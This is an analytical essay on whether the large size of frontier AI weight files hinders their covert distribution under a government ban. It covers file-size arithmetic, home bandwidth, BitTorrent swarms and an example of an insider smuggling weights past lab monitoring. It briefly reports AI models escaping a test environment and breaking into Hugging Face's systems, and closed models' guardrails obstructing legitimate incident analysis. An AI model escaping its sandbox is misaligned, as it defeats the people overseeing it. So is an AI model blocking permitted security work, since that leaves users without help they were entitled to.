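# File size and the covert distribution of frontier AI model weights

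## Weight files and the claim that their size protects them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer stores them as ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy, suitable software and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The largest models' files take up hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes, compared with a few gigabytes for a film. Some people argue that files this large are hard to pass around unnoticed, which would help a government enforce a ban on a dangerous model. Others reply that home broadband, file-sharing networks, cheap drives and compression have made size irrelevant.

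### What the holder of the file can do

Each number in the file is a parameter. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and the biggest have trillions. Kimi K3, launched by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI models with ordinary software, which people write and debug line by line. An automated process sets a model's parameters, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developing a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general ability available at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips, but copying the finished file takes none, so a person who obtains it gets the product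 of the training without the expense.

With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and sells access. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, and the developer can log what they ask, refuse a request or switch the service off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic did so because the US Commerce Department told it on 12 June that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, and it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

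The developer of an open-weight model has no such switch. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models, had reason to value this independence from the developer in July 2026. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion with closed models, their safety guardrails interfered because the work involved submitting real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on its own hardware to analyse a log of more than 17,000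 events.

A holder can also alter the model, usually by training it further on a small set of chosen examples, which changes the stored numbers. Companies do this for ordinary reasons. Thomson Reuters substantially retrained Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, to fit its standards of accuracy and neutrality, and runs it entirely within its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Further training can also remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to consider what a model can do without its safeguards, since a later holder can remove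 them.

Without a description of how the numbers fit together, model weights are a meaningless list. Publishers of open-weight models include this description. A thief of closed weights would have to steal or reconstruct it, but it adds almost nothing to the total size.

### Bits, bytes and transfer times

Computers store everything as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Eight bits make a byte, a billion bytes make a gigabyte (GB), and a thousand gigabytes make a terabyte (TB). The room that a parameter takes depends on the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one, commonly 16, 8 or 4. The size of a weight file follows from that:

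size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An imaginary model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB at 16 bits, 100 GB at 8 bits and 50 GB at 4 bits.

Internet providers usually quote speeds in megabits (millions of bits) per second, written Mbit/s. File sizes are given in bytes, which are eight bits each, so confusing the two units makes a transfer seem eight times faster than it is. A 100 Mbit/s connection carries at most 12.5 megabytes a second. At that rate, the 200 GB file takes 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours, and the 50 GB version takes a little over an hour.

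### Proposals to restrict models

File size becomes a policy matter once somebody proposes to forbid holding or sharing a model, and researchers who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development have proposed measures close to that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists ways to keep dangerous models from spreading. Developers could secure weights against theft, give only selected users access, or build models that run only on particular hardware, and governments could restrict open release. Barnett and colleagues judge that the technology for restricting release is ready, but that securing weights still needs significant effort and hardware-specific models lack working prototypes. They write that if powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. They do not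 list file size as a safeguard, although a large file might incidentally create the sort of obstacle that hardware-specific models would be designed to create.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who like Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would intervene earlier. States would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep in one place computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

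The question became pressing in the United States in July 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared near the top of several independent rankings. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered and dropped several such steps, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off US access without a licence, and allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The New York Times, as relayed by The Decoder, also reported that officials were discussing a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers. All of these measures target companies and would have largely failed to reach a private person with a copy on a drive at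 home.

The administration publicly accused Moonshot of a different kind of copying, covert distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), in this case Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions while the White House continued to defend open-weight models in general. Moonshot denied the charge, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the industry letter and spoke out against a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

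The threat then receded. In early August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, with a clause against interpreting it as restricting open models after release. By 20 November, AsiaOne reported, officials were considering a rule that would make US firms disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the models' developers. Beijing may go further with its own companies. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers would release basic capabilities freely but keep the most sensitive models for domestic use. That policy would also depend on whether weights can cross a border undetected.

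### Peng and MacCarthy on enforcement

The AI reporter Tony Peng thinks a US ban would fail. Peng writes that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad kept downloading. An article in Just Security makes a similar point about a hasty ban, arguing that nobody can recall weights already on someone's server.

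Peng's remark appears in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), which disputes it. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them and outlaw the dangerous ones that fail. Outlawed weights would not necessarily be easy to get, MacCarthy argues, because people would have to download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches those services. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive the models underground, where ordinary companies would not use them, and notes that governments keep laws against guns, copyright infringement and child pornography although some people break them. For facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction, MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China.

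Peng's argument is strong for models that are already public. Copies will have reached many countries before a regulator acts, and if nobody was trying to stop the copying, it makes little difference whether it took minutes or days. MacCarthy's reply is stronger for ordinary users than for determined ones. Someone who has the file can send it directly to another person or hand over a drive, without using a platform, and can run the model on privately owned machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2. Neither discusses file size in their exchange. But size would close much of this gap in MacCarthy's reply if it made private copying slow and conspicuous, which anyone making the size argument has to show.

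### The size argument, premise by premise

People usually appeal to size in passing. Reconstructed in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The weight files of frontier models are very large.
2. Moving such a file takes a long time or needs unusual equipment.
3. Somebody is likely to notice such a transfer.
4. The file cannot shrink much without losing the ability that made the model worth banning.
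5. No smaller model offers that ability.
6. Premises 1 to 5 will stay true.

The size of weight files hinders covert distribution, which means passing copies to unauthorized people without the owner or the authorities noticing.

The claim that size "obstructs" copying is modest. Size could make copying harder, or raise the risk of getting caught, without preventing it. That might still help an enforcement agency, though how much depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. Small obstacles add up if the aim is to keep a model out of general use, but a delay of some days is worth little if a single extra copy in the wrong hands could bring catastrophe.

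The premises about transfer do not follow from one another. A very large file is easy to move if connections and drives have grown along with it, and a slow transfer can go unnoticed where nobody is watching or where the neighbours create as much traffic by streaming video. File-sharing software gives a reason to doubt premise 2 in particular. In BitTorrent, the computers downloading a file form a swarm and pass one another the pieces they already have, so the original uploader does not have to send the whole file to everyone. A member that has the complete file and uploads it is called a seed.

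Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule out substitutes, because even if moving the full file is slow and conspicuous, a distributor could send something smaller. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes how a larger base model behaves. It is useless alone, but a recipient who already has the base model needs nothing else. Either method would count against premise 4 if enough of the dangerous ability survived. Distillation bears on premise 5 because the student is a different model with its own file, which a ban on the teacher's weights might not cover.

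The last premise is about time. Algorithmic efficiency rises as methods improve, so a given amount of computing or number of parameters yields more ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to train a model to a given level fall by a factor of three each year, and they warn that if this continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their figure measures only the computing used in training, so we would need separate evidence to know whether the files shrink at a similar pace. The largest models may also keep growing, which would make the newest frontier file harder to move even as last year's abilities fit into a smaller one.

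### Four stages between the developer and a user

Weights can "get out" in several stages, and file size may not matter equally in each. The first stage is copying the weights from a guarded source, such as the servers of a company with a closed model. The owner controls those servers and can limit what leaves them. This stage doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer releases the weights publicly.

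The next transfers are among willing holders, who already know one another or can make contact, can wait, and choose the method. No owner guards the copy any longer, and the authorities may not know it exists.

Distributing a model to the general public is harder to do covertly. Strangers have to be able to find the file, so someone must host it and announce where it is, and investigators can read the same announcement. The public platforms mentioned in the reply to Peng distribute files this way. A ban that removed a model from them could sharply reduce its audience, though private copies would remain.

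Finally, someone has to run the model, so Peng's "bad actors abroad" would need suitable machines after the download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone with access to the needed computing power can download and use. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each word they produce, but the computer must still store all of them. The cloud companies that MacCarthy names and the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips matter chiefly at this stage.

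If an employee tried to smuggle a hypothetical 1 TB file out of a laboratory that bars portable drives and limits traffic leaving the machines with the weights to 10 Mbit/s, the transfer would take 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. Security staff would have that long to detect it. If they missed it, the employee could then copy the file for a friend onto an external drive that writes 200 megabytes a second. This would take under an hour and a half, without sending any data over a monitored network. The file would be the same size, but security staff could no longer slow or detect the transfer. The friend might still lack a computer with enough memory to run the model. Size would then be an obstacle again, but one that doesn't depend on security staff and that a better computer would remove.

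## How large frontier weight files are

The 1 TB file in the smuggling example was hypothetical, but real frontier weight files are similar in size. Anyone can check this for open-weight models by looking up the download size. Developers of closed models don't publish the figure, so outsiders have to infer it from a model's price, speed and breadth of knowledge.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot publishes enough about Kimi K3 to reconstruct the size of its file almost exactly. The model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the storage format of its 2.8 trillion parameters as MXFP4. In this format each number takes 4 bits, and every block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per number. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper about running models in this format, therefore counts 4.25 bits per parameter. The formula for file size then gives:

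2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 TB

The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 TB on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recorded this size in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights.

The extra 70 GB comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and nearly all its parameters belong to small networks called experts, with 896 in each of 92 layers. According to a passage from the technical report that a user quotes on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face discussion page, only these experts are in MXFP4. Everything else stays at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

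The dimensions on the model page allow a finer calculation of the file size. Each expert has about 33 million parameters, so the experts total about 2.72 trillion parameters and take up 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each word. About 49 billion of those are in the 16 experts used in each layer, which leaves 55 billion outside the experts. If those 55 billion are stored at 16 bits each, they add 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB, the same as the actual download. Parameters outside the experts are only 2% of the total but take up 7% of the file.

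Moonshot switched K3's experts to 4 bits for the later stages of training, so that the model would adapt to the lower precision, and published the result. It did not release a version at 16 bits throughout, which would take 5.6 TB. Anyone who wants to shrink K3 therefore has to start from about 4 bits per parameter, and can save much less space than if they started from 16.

Moonshot AI splits the weights into 96 files, most of them about 17 GB, each about the size of a few films. A recipient needs all 96 to run the model, but they could arrive on different days and by different routes.

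### Other open-weight models

At its launch, K3 was set to become the largest known open-weight model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The previous largest, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 1.6 trillion parameters. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised to release its weights as well. Qwen3.8-Max would take up about 1.3 TB in K3's format.

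Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 5 November 2026, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Moonshot trained K3 further and replaced some of its attention layers, so the new model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. The article gives a file size of about 1.4 TB, assuming exactly 4 bits per parameter. The download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is labelled "8-bit precision", and a full 8 bits per parameter would double the size to 2.8 TB. A size close to K3's 1.56 TB seems more likely because the model is a continuation of K3.

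DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, according to NVIDIA's software catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型*, a dashboard that compares how models run on different chips, lists V4's expert weights at 4 bits each and most of the other weights at 8. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters and also uses 49 billion at a time, according to Franzen's (2026) *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The article came out before the weights, which Mistral published later in October.

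Two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen team differ widely in size. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 125 billion parameters plus a lookup table with another 51 billion. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* reports that the official download, which stores most of these numbers at 8 bits each, is 173 GB. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the Qwen team promoted for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself, has 35 billion parameters.

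| Model | Parameters | Precision | Size of weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4-bit experts, the rest higher | 1.56 TB (published) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | assumed to match K3 | about 1.56 TB (calculated) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4-bit experts, most of the rest 8-bit | about 0.85 TB (calculated) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 4-bit or 16-bit, for comparison | 0.5 TB or 2 TB (calculated) |
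| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | mostly 8-bit | 173 GB (published) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 8-bit or 4.25-bit, for comparison | 35 GB or 19 GB (calculated) |

The calculated sizes are probably off by a few per cent, as the simple calculation for K3 was. That error is small compared with the differences between models, since K3's file is about 80 times the size of the smallest one in the table. Premise 1 is therefore true of the largest open-weight models, whose files run from about half a terabyte to a terabyte and a half at the precision developers now favour, but false of many useful smaller models.

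Some of these models are behind the frontier, and closed models still lead on some measures. Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model, Ergo, with results on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 85% and 81% of these tasks. Ergo solved 65%, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 59% and Mistral Large 4 solved 39%. But on DeepSWE, a public programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 78% and both closed models scored 71%. The downloads are therefore a fair guide to the size of models near the frontier, but a ban might well target a closed model more capable than any of the open ones.

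### Why mixture-of-experts files are so large

In an ordinary, or dense, neural network, every parameter helps produce every word. A mixture-of-experts model has a small router in each layer that scores the experts for each word and sends the word to the highest-scoring few. In K3, the router picks 16 of the 896 experts, and two more always run. The router may pick a quite different set for the next word, so the file has to include every expert.

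As a result, K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one word. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 3% and Mistral Large 4 about 5%. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would do roughly as much arithmetic per word as K3, but its file would take about 55 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, while K3's file is 28 times as large.

Before Moonshot disclosed that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per word, DeepLearning.AI's article estimated about 50 billion. That is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, which would be correct if the model consisted entirely of experts. The true figure is about twice as high because the attention layers and other shared parts also run for every word.

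Developers accept the larger file because adding parameters gives the model room for more knowledge, while the computation needed to produce each word rises much less. Moonshot reports that K3's design made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its predecessor, K2, and credits part of this to using a smaller share of the experts at a time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes the same idea further with a lookup table that makes up about 51 GB of the download but adds almost nothing to the arithmetic, because the model only reads entries from the table and never multiplies by the whole of it.

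All this helps the size argument, because it makes files larger than the computing used to train the models would suggest. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ many times over in size, so a limit on computing, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is a poor guide to how big a file anyone would have to smuggle.

### Estimating closed models from price and speed

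OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have, but anyone can see their prices and response speeds, which both depend partly on size. To produce a word, the chips must fetch the parameters involved from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a larger model tends to be slower and more expensive.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research institute Epoch AI in December 2024, Erdil (2024) used prices and speeds to estimate the size of the leading models of the time. Erdil started from the original GPT-4, which was assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, against at most about 55 for the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil combined these figures with a model of what it costs to run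 a network on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15, Erdil guessed 400 billion.

If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion, their weights would have taken 400 GB and 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 100 GB and 200 GB at 4 bits. So the most capable models of late 2024 may have had much smaller files than K3 has now.

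K3, whose size is known, shows that the method is unreliable for newer models. DeepLearning.AI's article gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens and its speed as 62 tokens a second. Erdil inferred 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost exactly the same figures, but K3 has seven times as many. Newer chips, 4-bit storage and sparse use of experts have all made large models cheaper to run. A company's profit margin also affects the price, and outsiders rarely know it. Even an estimate that allowed for all of these would tell us more about the number of parameters used for each token than about the total number in the file.

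### Estimating closed models from obscure facts

Another way to estimate a model's parameter count is to test how much it has memorised. A model can solve a maths problem by reasoning, but it cannot deduce the year a small museum opened, so it must have stored that fact during training. Stored facts take up room in the parameters, so a model that can recall more obscure facts should have more parameters.

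In April 2026, the chief scientist of an AI start-up published a test based on this reasoning. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, running from facts that a tiny model knows to ones that even a leading model misses. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or the field of a little-known computer scientist. The scientist gave the test to 89 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

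score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

A perfect score is 1, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 percentage points. Putting a closed model's score into the equation and solving for the number of parameters gives an estimate of the model's size. For GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, the estimate was 9.7 trillion parameters.

Because the equation contains a logarithm, small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimated size. A score that is 5 points too high more than doubles the estimate. The 9.7 trillion estimate therefore had a wide range, from 3.2 to 29 trillion.

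Two other researchers soon reran the analysis and found more serious problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the harder tiers should have been negative. The published code replaced these negative scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, so a high score corresponded to a much bigger model. The researchers also found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answers. Some asked about a computer scientist who shared a name with another one.

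Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers cautioned against treating even this figure as a confident estimate. They regarded it mainly as evidence that the method depends too much on arbitrary choices.

The test's creator largely agreed. In reruns of the analysis, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, whether the zero floor was kept, and whether all the open models were included or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The creator conceded that the honest thing would have been to report a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

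A revised version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 doubtful questions and uses 93 open-weight models. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Converted into files, the three estimates look like this, with the 90% interval in brackets:

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | File at 4 bits | File at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
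| Original paper | 9.7 trillion (3.2 to 29) | 4.8 TB (1.6 to 14.5) | 19 TB (6.4 to 58) |
| Reanalysis | 1.5 trillion (0.256 to 8.3) | 0.73 TB (0.13 to 4.2) | 2.9 TB (0.51 to 16.6) |
| Revised paper | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | 2.4 TB (0.75 to 7.6) | 9.4 TB (3 to 30) |

The range in the reanalysis is too wide to help much in judging the size argument. At the low end, GPT-5.5 would take up 128 GB at 4 bits per parameter, less than the official download of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. At the high end, it would take up 16.6 TB at 16 bits, more than ten times as much as K3. The revised paper's range is narrower in relative terms, but only two of its open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, so any estimate above that size is based on very little data.

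Training a model to decline questions when it is unsure also lowers its estimated size. The revised paper estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. Opus 4.8 refuses to answer far more often, and a refusal earns no points, so the paper treats its figures for such models as lower bounds. To find out how big a stolen file would be, a government would do better to ask the developer than to rely on any of these estimates.

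A thief also might not take the largest version. The developer may keep a 16-bit copy for further training and run a smaller one to serve customers. The smaller copy would be quicker to steal and ready to run. The 16-bit copy could be as much as four times its size, which is the ratio between the last two columns of the table.

### Rare facts need as much room as before

The obscure-facts test gave a second result, which has held up better than the size estimates. Other research had suggested that the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests was halving about every three months. If the same were true of memorised facts, a 2026 model should store far more of them than a 2023 model of the same size.

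The score at a fixed number of parameters changed by about −0.1 percentage points a month across 96 open-weight models released between 2023 and April 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The halving trend would have implied a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Further checks by the researchers who had lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out models that reason at length before answering, and scored the test with and without the zero floor. In every version, the change stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. The revised paper extends the period to June 2026 and finds much the same.

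On reasoning, by contrast, the revised paper finds that open-weight models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more reasoning skill, but not a greater number of rare facts, into the same number of parameters.

The facts also seem to be spread over the whole of a mixture-of-experts model. In the original paper, the total number of parameters explained 79% of the variation in such models' scores, while the number used for each word explained 51%. According to the reanalysis, this overstates the difference, because most of the models use a similar number of parameters per word, between about 10 and 40 billion. The total has only a small advantage when measured by the typical error in guessing a model's size, which is a factor of 1.49 with the total and 1.69 with the number used per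 word. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a copy with many of the experts removed would have lost some facts.

The size argument then depends largely on what makes a model dangerous. If it is broad recall of rare technical details, the file will probably have to stay large, which supports premises 4 and 5. If it is skill at planning or at finding software flaws, parameter counts offer much less protection, since models of a fixed size have been improving quickly at reasoning. Most harmful tasks presumably need some of each. A user could also make up for a small model's poor recall by giving it reference documents to search, which for a specialised subject would take up far less space than a terabyte of weights.

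## Moving a copy over home connections, file-sharing networks and physical drives

Premise 2 of the size argument is that moving a frontier model's file takes a long time or needs unusual equipment. Kimi K3 is a good test of this premise because its 1.56 TB download is among the largest available to the public.

### Sending the file from one home to another

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

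transfer time in seconds = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

K3's 1.56 TB is 12.48 trillion bits. Transferring it takes 7.2 days at 20 Mbit/s, about 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s, and 3.5 hours at 1,000 Mbit/s, or 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), which many fibre providers sell to households. Real transfers take a little longer because each packet of data includes addressing information as well as part of the file, and because other devices in the home share the connection.

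Peng's remark that published weights spread around the world in minutes is therefore true of only some models. A gigabit connection could move a 19 GB version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two and a half minutes. Moving K3 in ten minutes would require about 21 Gbit/s, far faster than almost any home connection.

A file sent from one household to another can travel only as fast as the slower of the sender's upload speed and the receiver's download speed. This is usually the upload speed, since cable and wireless providers give most of their capacity to downloads. Fibre providers tend to offer similar speeds in both directions.

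Ookla publishes median speeds from the Speedtest tests that people run on their own connections. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: U.S. dominates global WiFi 7* gives the medians for US fixed lines in the first quarter of 2026 as 316 Mbit/s for downloads and 68 Mbit/s for uploads. SpeedOf.Me, a rival testing service, found much lower speeds across 119 countries in the first half of the year, with a median download of 33.9 Mbit/s and an average upload of 19.9 Mbit/s, according to the British broadband news site ISPreview. The table converts these and some other measured speeds into transfer times for K3.

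| Connection | Download speed (Mbit/s) | Time to receive K3 | Upload speed (Mbit/s) | Time to send K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T Fiber, US | 375 | 9 hours | 321 | 11 hours |
| US fixed lines, median | 316 | 11 hours | 68 | 2.1 days |
| T-Mobile fixed wireless, US | 223 | 16 hours | 18 | 8 days |
| SpeedOf.Me, desktop computers | 92 | 38 hours | 39 | 3.7 days |
| SpeedOf.Me, global figure | 34 | 4.3 days | 20 | 7.3 days |

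The AT&T figures, from IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla's U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*, show that fibre customers can send data almost as fast as they receive it. Fixed wireless services, which connect homes through the mobile network, are much slower at sending than receiving. T-Mobile's customers could download K3 in less than a day but would need eight days to upload it, even though T-Mobile had the fastest upload speed of the three large US providers in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: U.S. Fixed Wireless Access Crosses 17 Million Connections*. AT&T's wireless service had a median upload speed of about 10 Mbit/s, at which K3 would take two weeks. In 48 states, fewer than 40% of the fixed wireless users who tested their speed reached the US regulator's minimum standard for broadband, 100 Mbit/s down and 20 Mbit/s up.

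The global figure of 33.9 Mbit/s probably understates what a typical tester gets. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* lists 92 Mbit/s for desktop computers and 48 Mbit/s for mobile devices. A median of all the tests pooled together could not be lower than both, so SpeedOf.Me presumably gives every country the same weight, however many tests it contributes. ISPreview also cautions that such tests partly reflect slow Wi-Fi and the packages people choose to buy, so the local network can often go faster.

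Speeds still differ widely between countries. SpeedOf.Me found that the fastest country was more than six times as fast as the slowest, so a download that takes one day in the fastest would take more than six days in the slowest. National income is only a rough guide to which countries are fast. Vietnam's fixed broadband passed 320 Mbit/s in October 2026 and ranked seventh in the world on Ookla's index, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam climbs to seventh globally for fixed broadband speed* (2026).

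The US median upload speed tripled between early 2022 and early 2026, while the median download speed rose by 76%. At the median upload speed, a file the size of K3 would have taken more than six days to send in early 2022, compared with two days now.

Some providers also cap how much data a household can move each month. The US cable company Comcast for years capped many customers at 1.2 TB, and K3 alone would exceed that. Going over a cap usually brings an extra charge, which a customer could avoid by downloading half of K3's 96 files in one month and half in the next. A tight cap is a more serious obstacle, since someone with 100 GB a month on a mobile plan would need nearly 16 months.

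A week-long transfer is a small inconvenience for a sender who can leave a computer running for seven nights, and the software resumes by itself after an interruption. The delay matters much more to someone who has only brief access to the weights or has to send the file to many people.

### How BitTorrent divides the work

Sending K3 to 1,000 people one after another from a home connection with a 20 Mbit/s upload speed would take about 20 years. A BitTorrent swarm avoids this because the receivers also upload to each other.

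The software splits the file into equal-sized pieces, and members can pass on each piece as soon as it arrives. They find one another through an application that gives each newcomer the contact details of randomly chosen members.

The person who first shares the file also creates a small index, the torrent, which lists a hash for every piece. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different code. When a piece arrives, the receiver's software calculates its hash and compares it with the one in the index. If the two differ, the software discards the piece and fetches it again, so members can safely take pieces from strangers with bad connections or bad intentions. The check only shows that a piece matches the index. Someone could make an index for altered or fake weights and every piece would pass, so receivers still need some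 reason to trust whoever made the torrent.

*Optimal Scheduling of Peer-to-Peer File Dissemination*, by Mundinger, Weber and Weiss, analysed the method mathematically for files of up to a few gigabytes, at a time when pieces were typically a quarter of a megabyte. K3 would have over six million pieces of that size, so people who share very large files choose bigger ones. With 16 MB pieces, K3 would have 97,500. The original version of BitTorrent uses a 20-byte hash for each piece, so the hashes for the entire model would take up about 2 MB.

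Splitting the file makes an enormous difference to the speed. Mundinger and colleagues proved that if the source and all N receivers upload at the same speed u, and the file has size F and M pieces, then the shortest possible time to supply everyone is:

T = (F ÷ u) × (1 + ⌊log₂ N⌋ ÷ M)

The brackets around the logarithm mean rounding down to a whole number. For 1,000 receivers, the logarithm rounds down to 9.

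If everyone uploads at 20 Mbit/s, F ÷ u is 7.2 days. If nobody splits the file, M is 1, and each person has to receive all of K3 before sending it to anyone else. The number of holders then doubles every 7.2 days and passes 1,000 after ten rounds, or 72 days. If the file is split into 97,500 pieces, the same 1,000 people could all have the model in 7.2 days plus 58 seconds.

That result assumes a perfect schedule, but a real swarm has no central controller to set one. Mundinger and colleagues therefore also studied a crude strategy in which members exchange pieces at random. The expected time grew with the size of the swarm in much the same way as the ideal time did, and they concluded that real swarms should come close to the ideal.

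### The shortest time for a whole swarm

Most swarms have members with different speeds. Kumar and Ross (2006), in *Peer-Assisted File Distribution*, stated the general problem: some computers are seeds, others want a copy, and the aim is to supply all of them as early as possible. For a single seed, the time cannot be less than the largest of these three amounts:

- F ÷ the seed's upload speed
- F ÷ the slowest receiver's download speed
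- N × F ÷ the total upload speed of the seed and all the receivers

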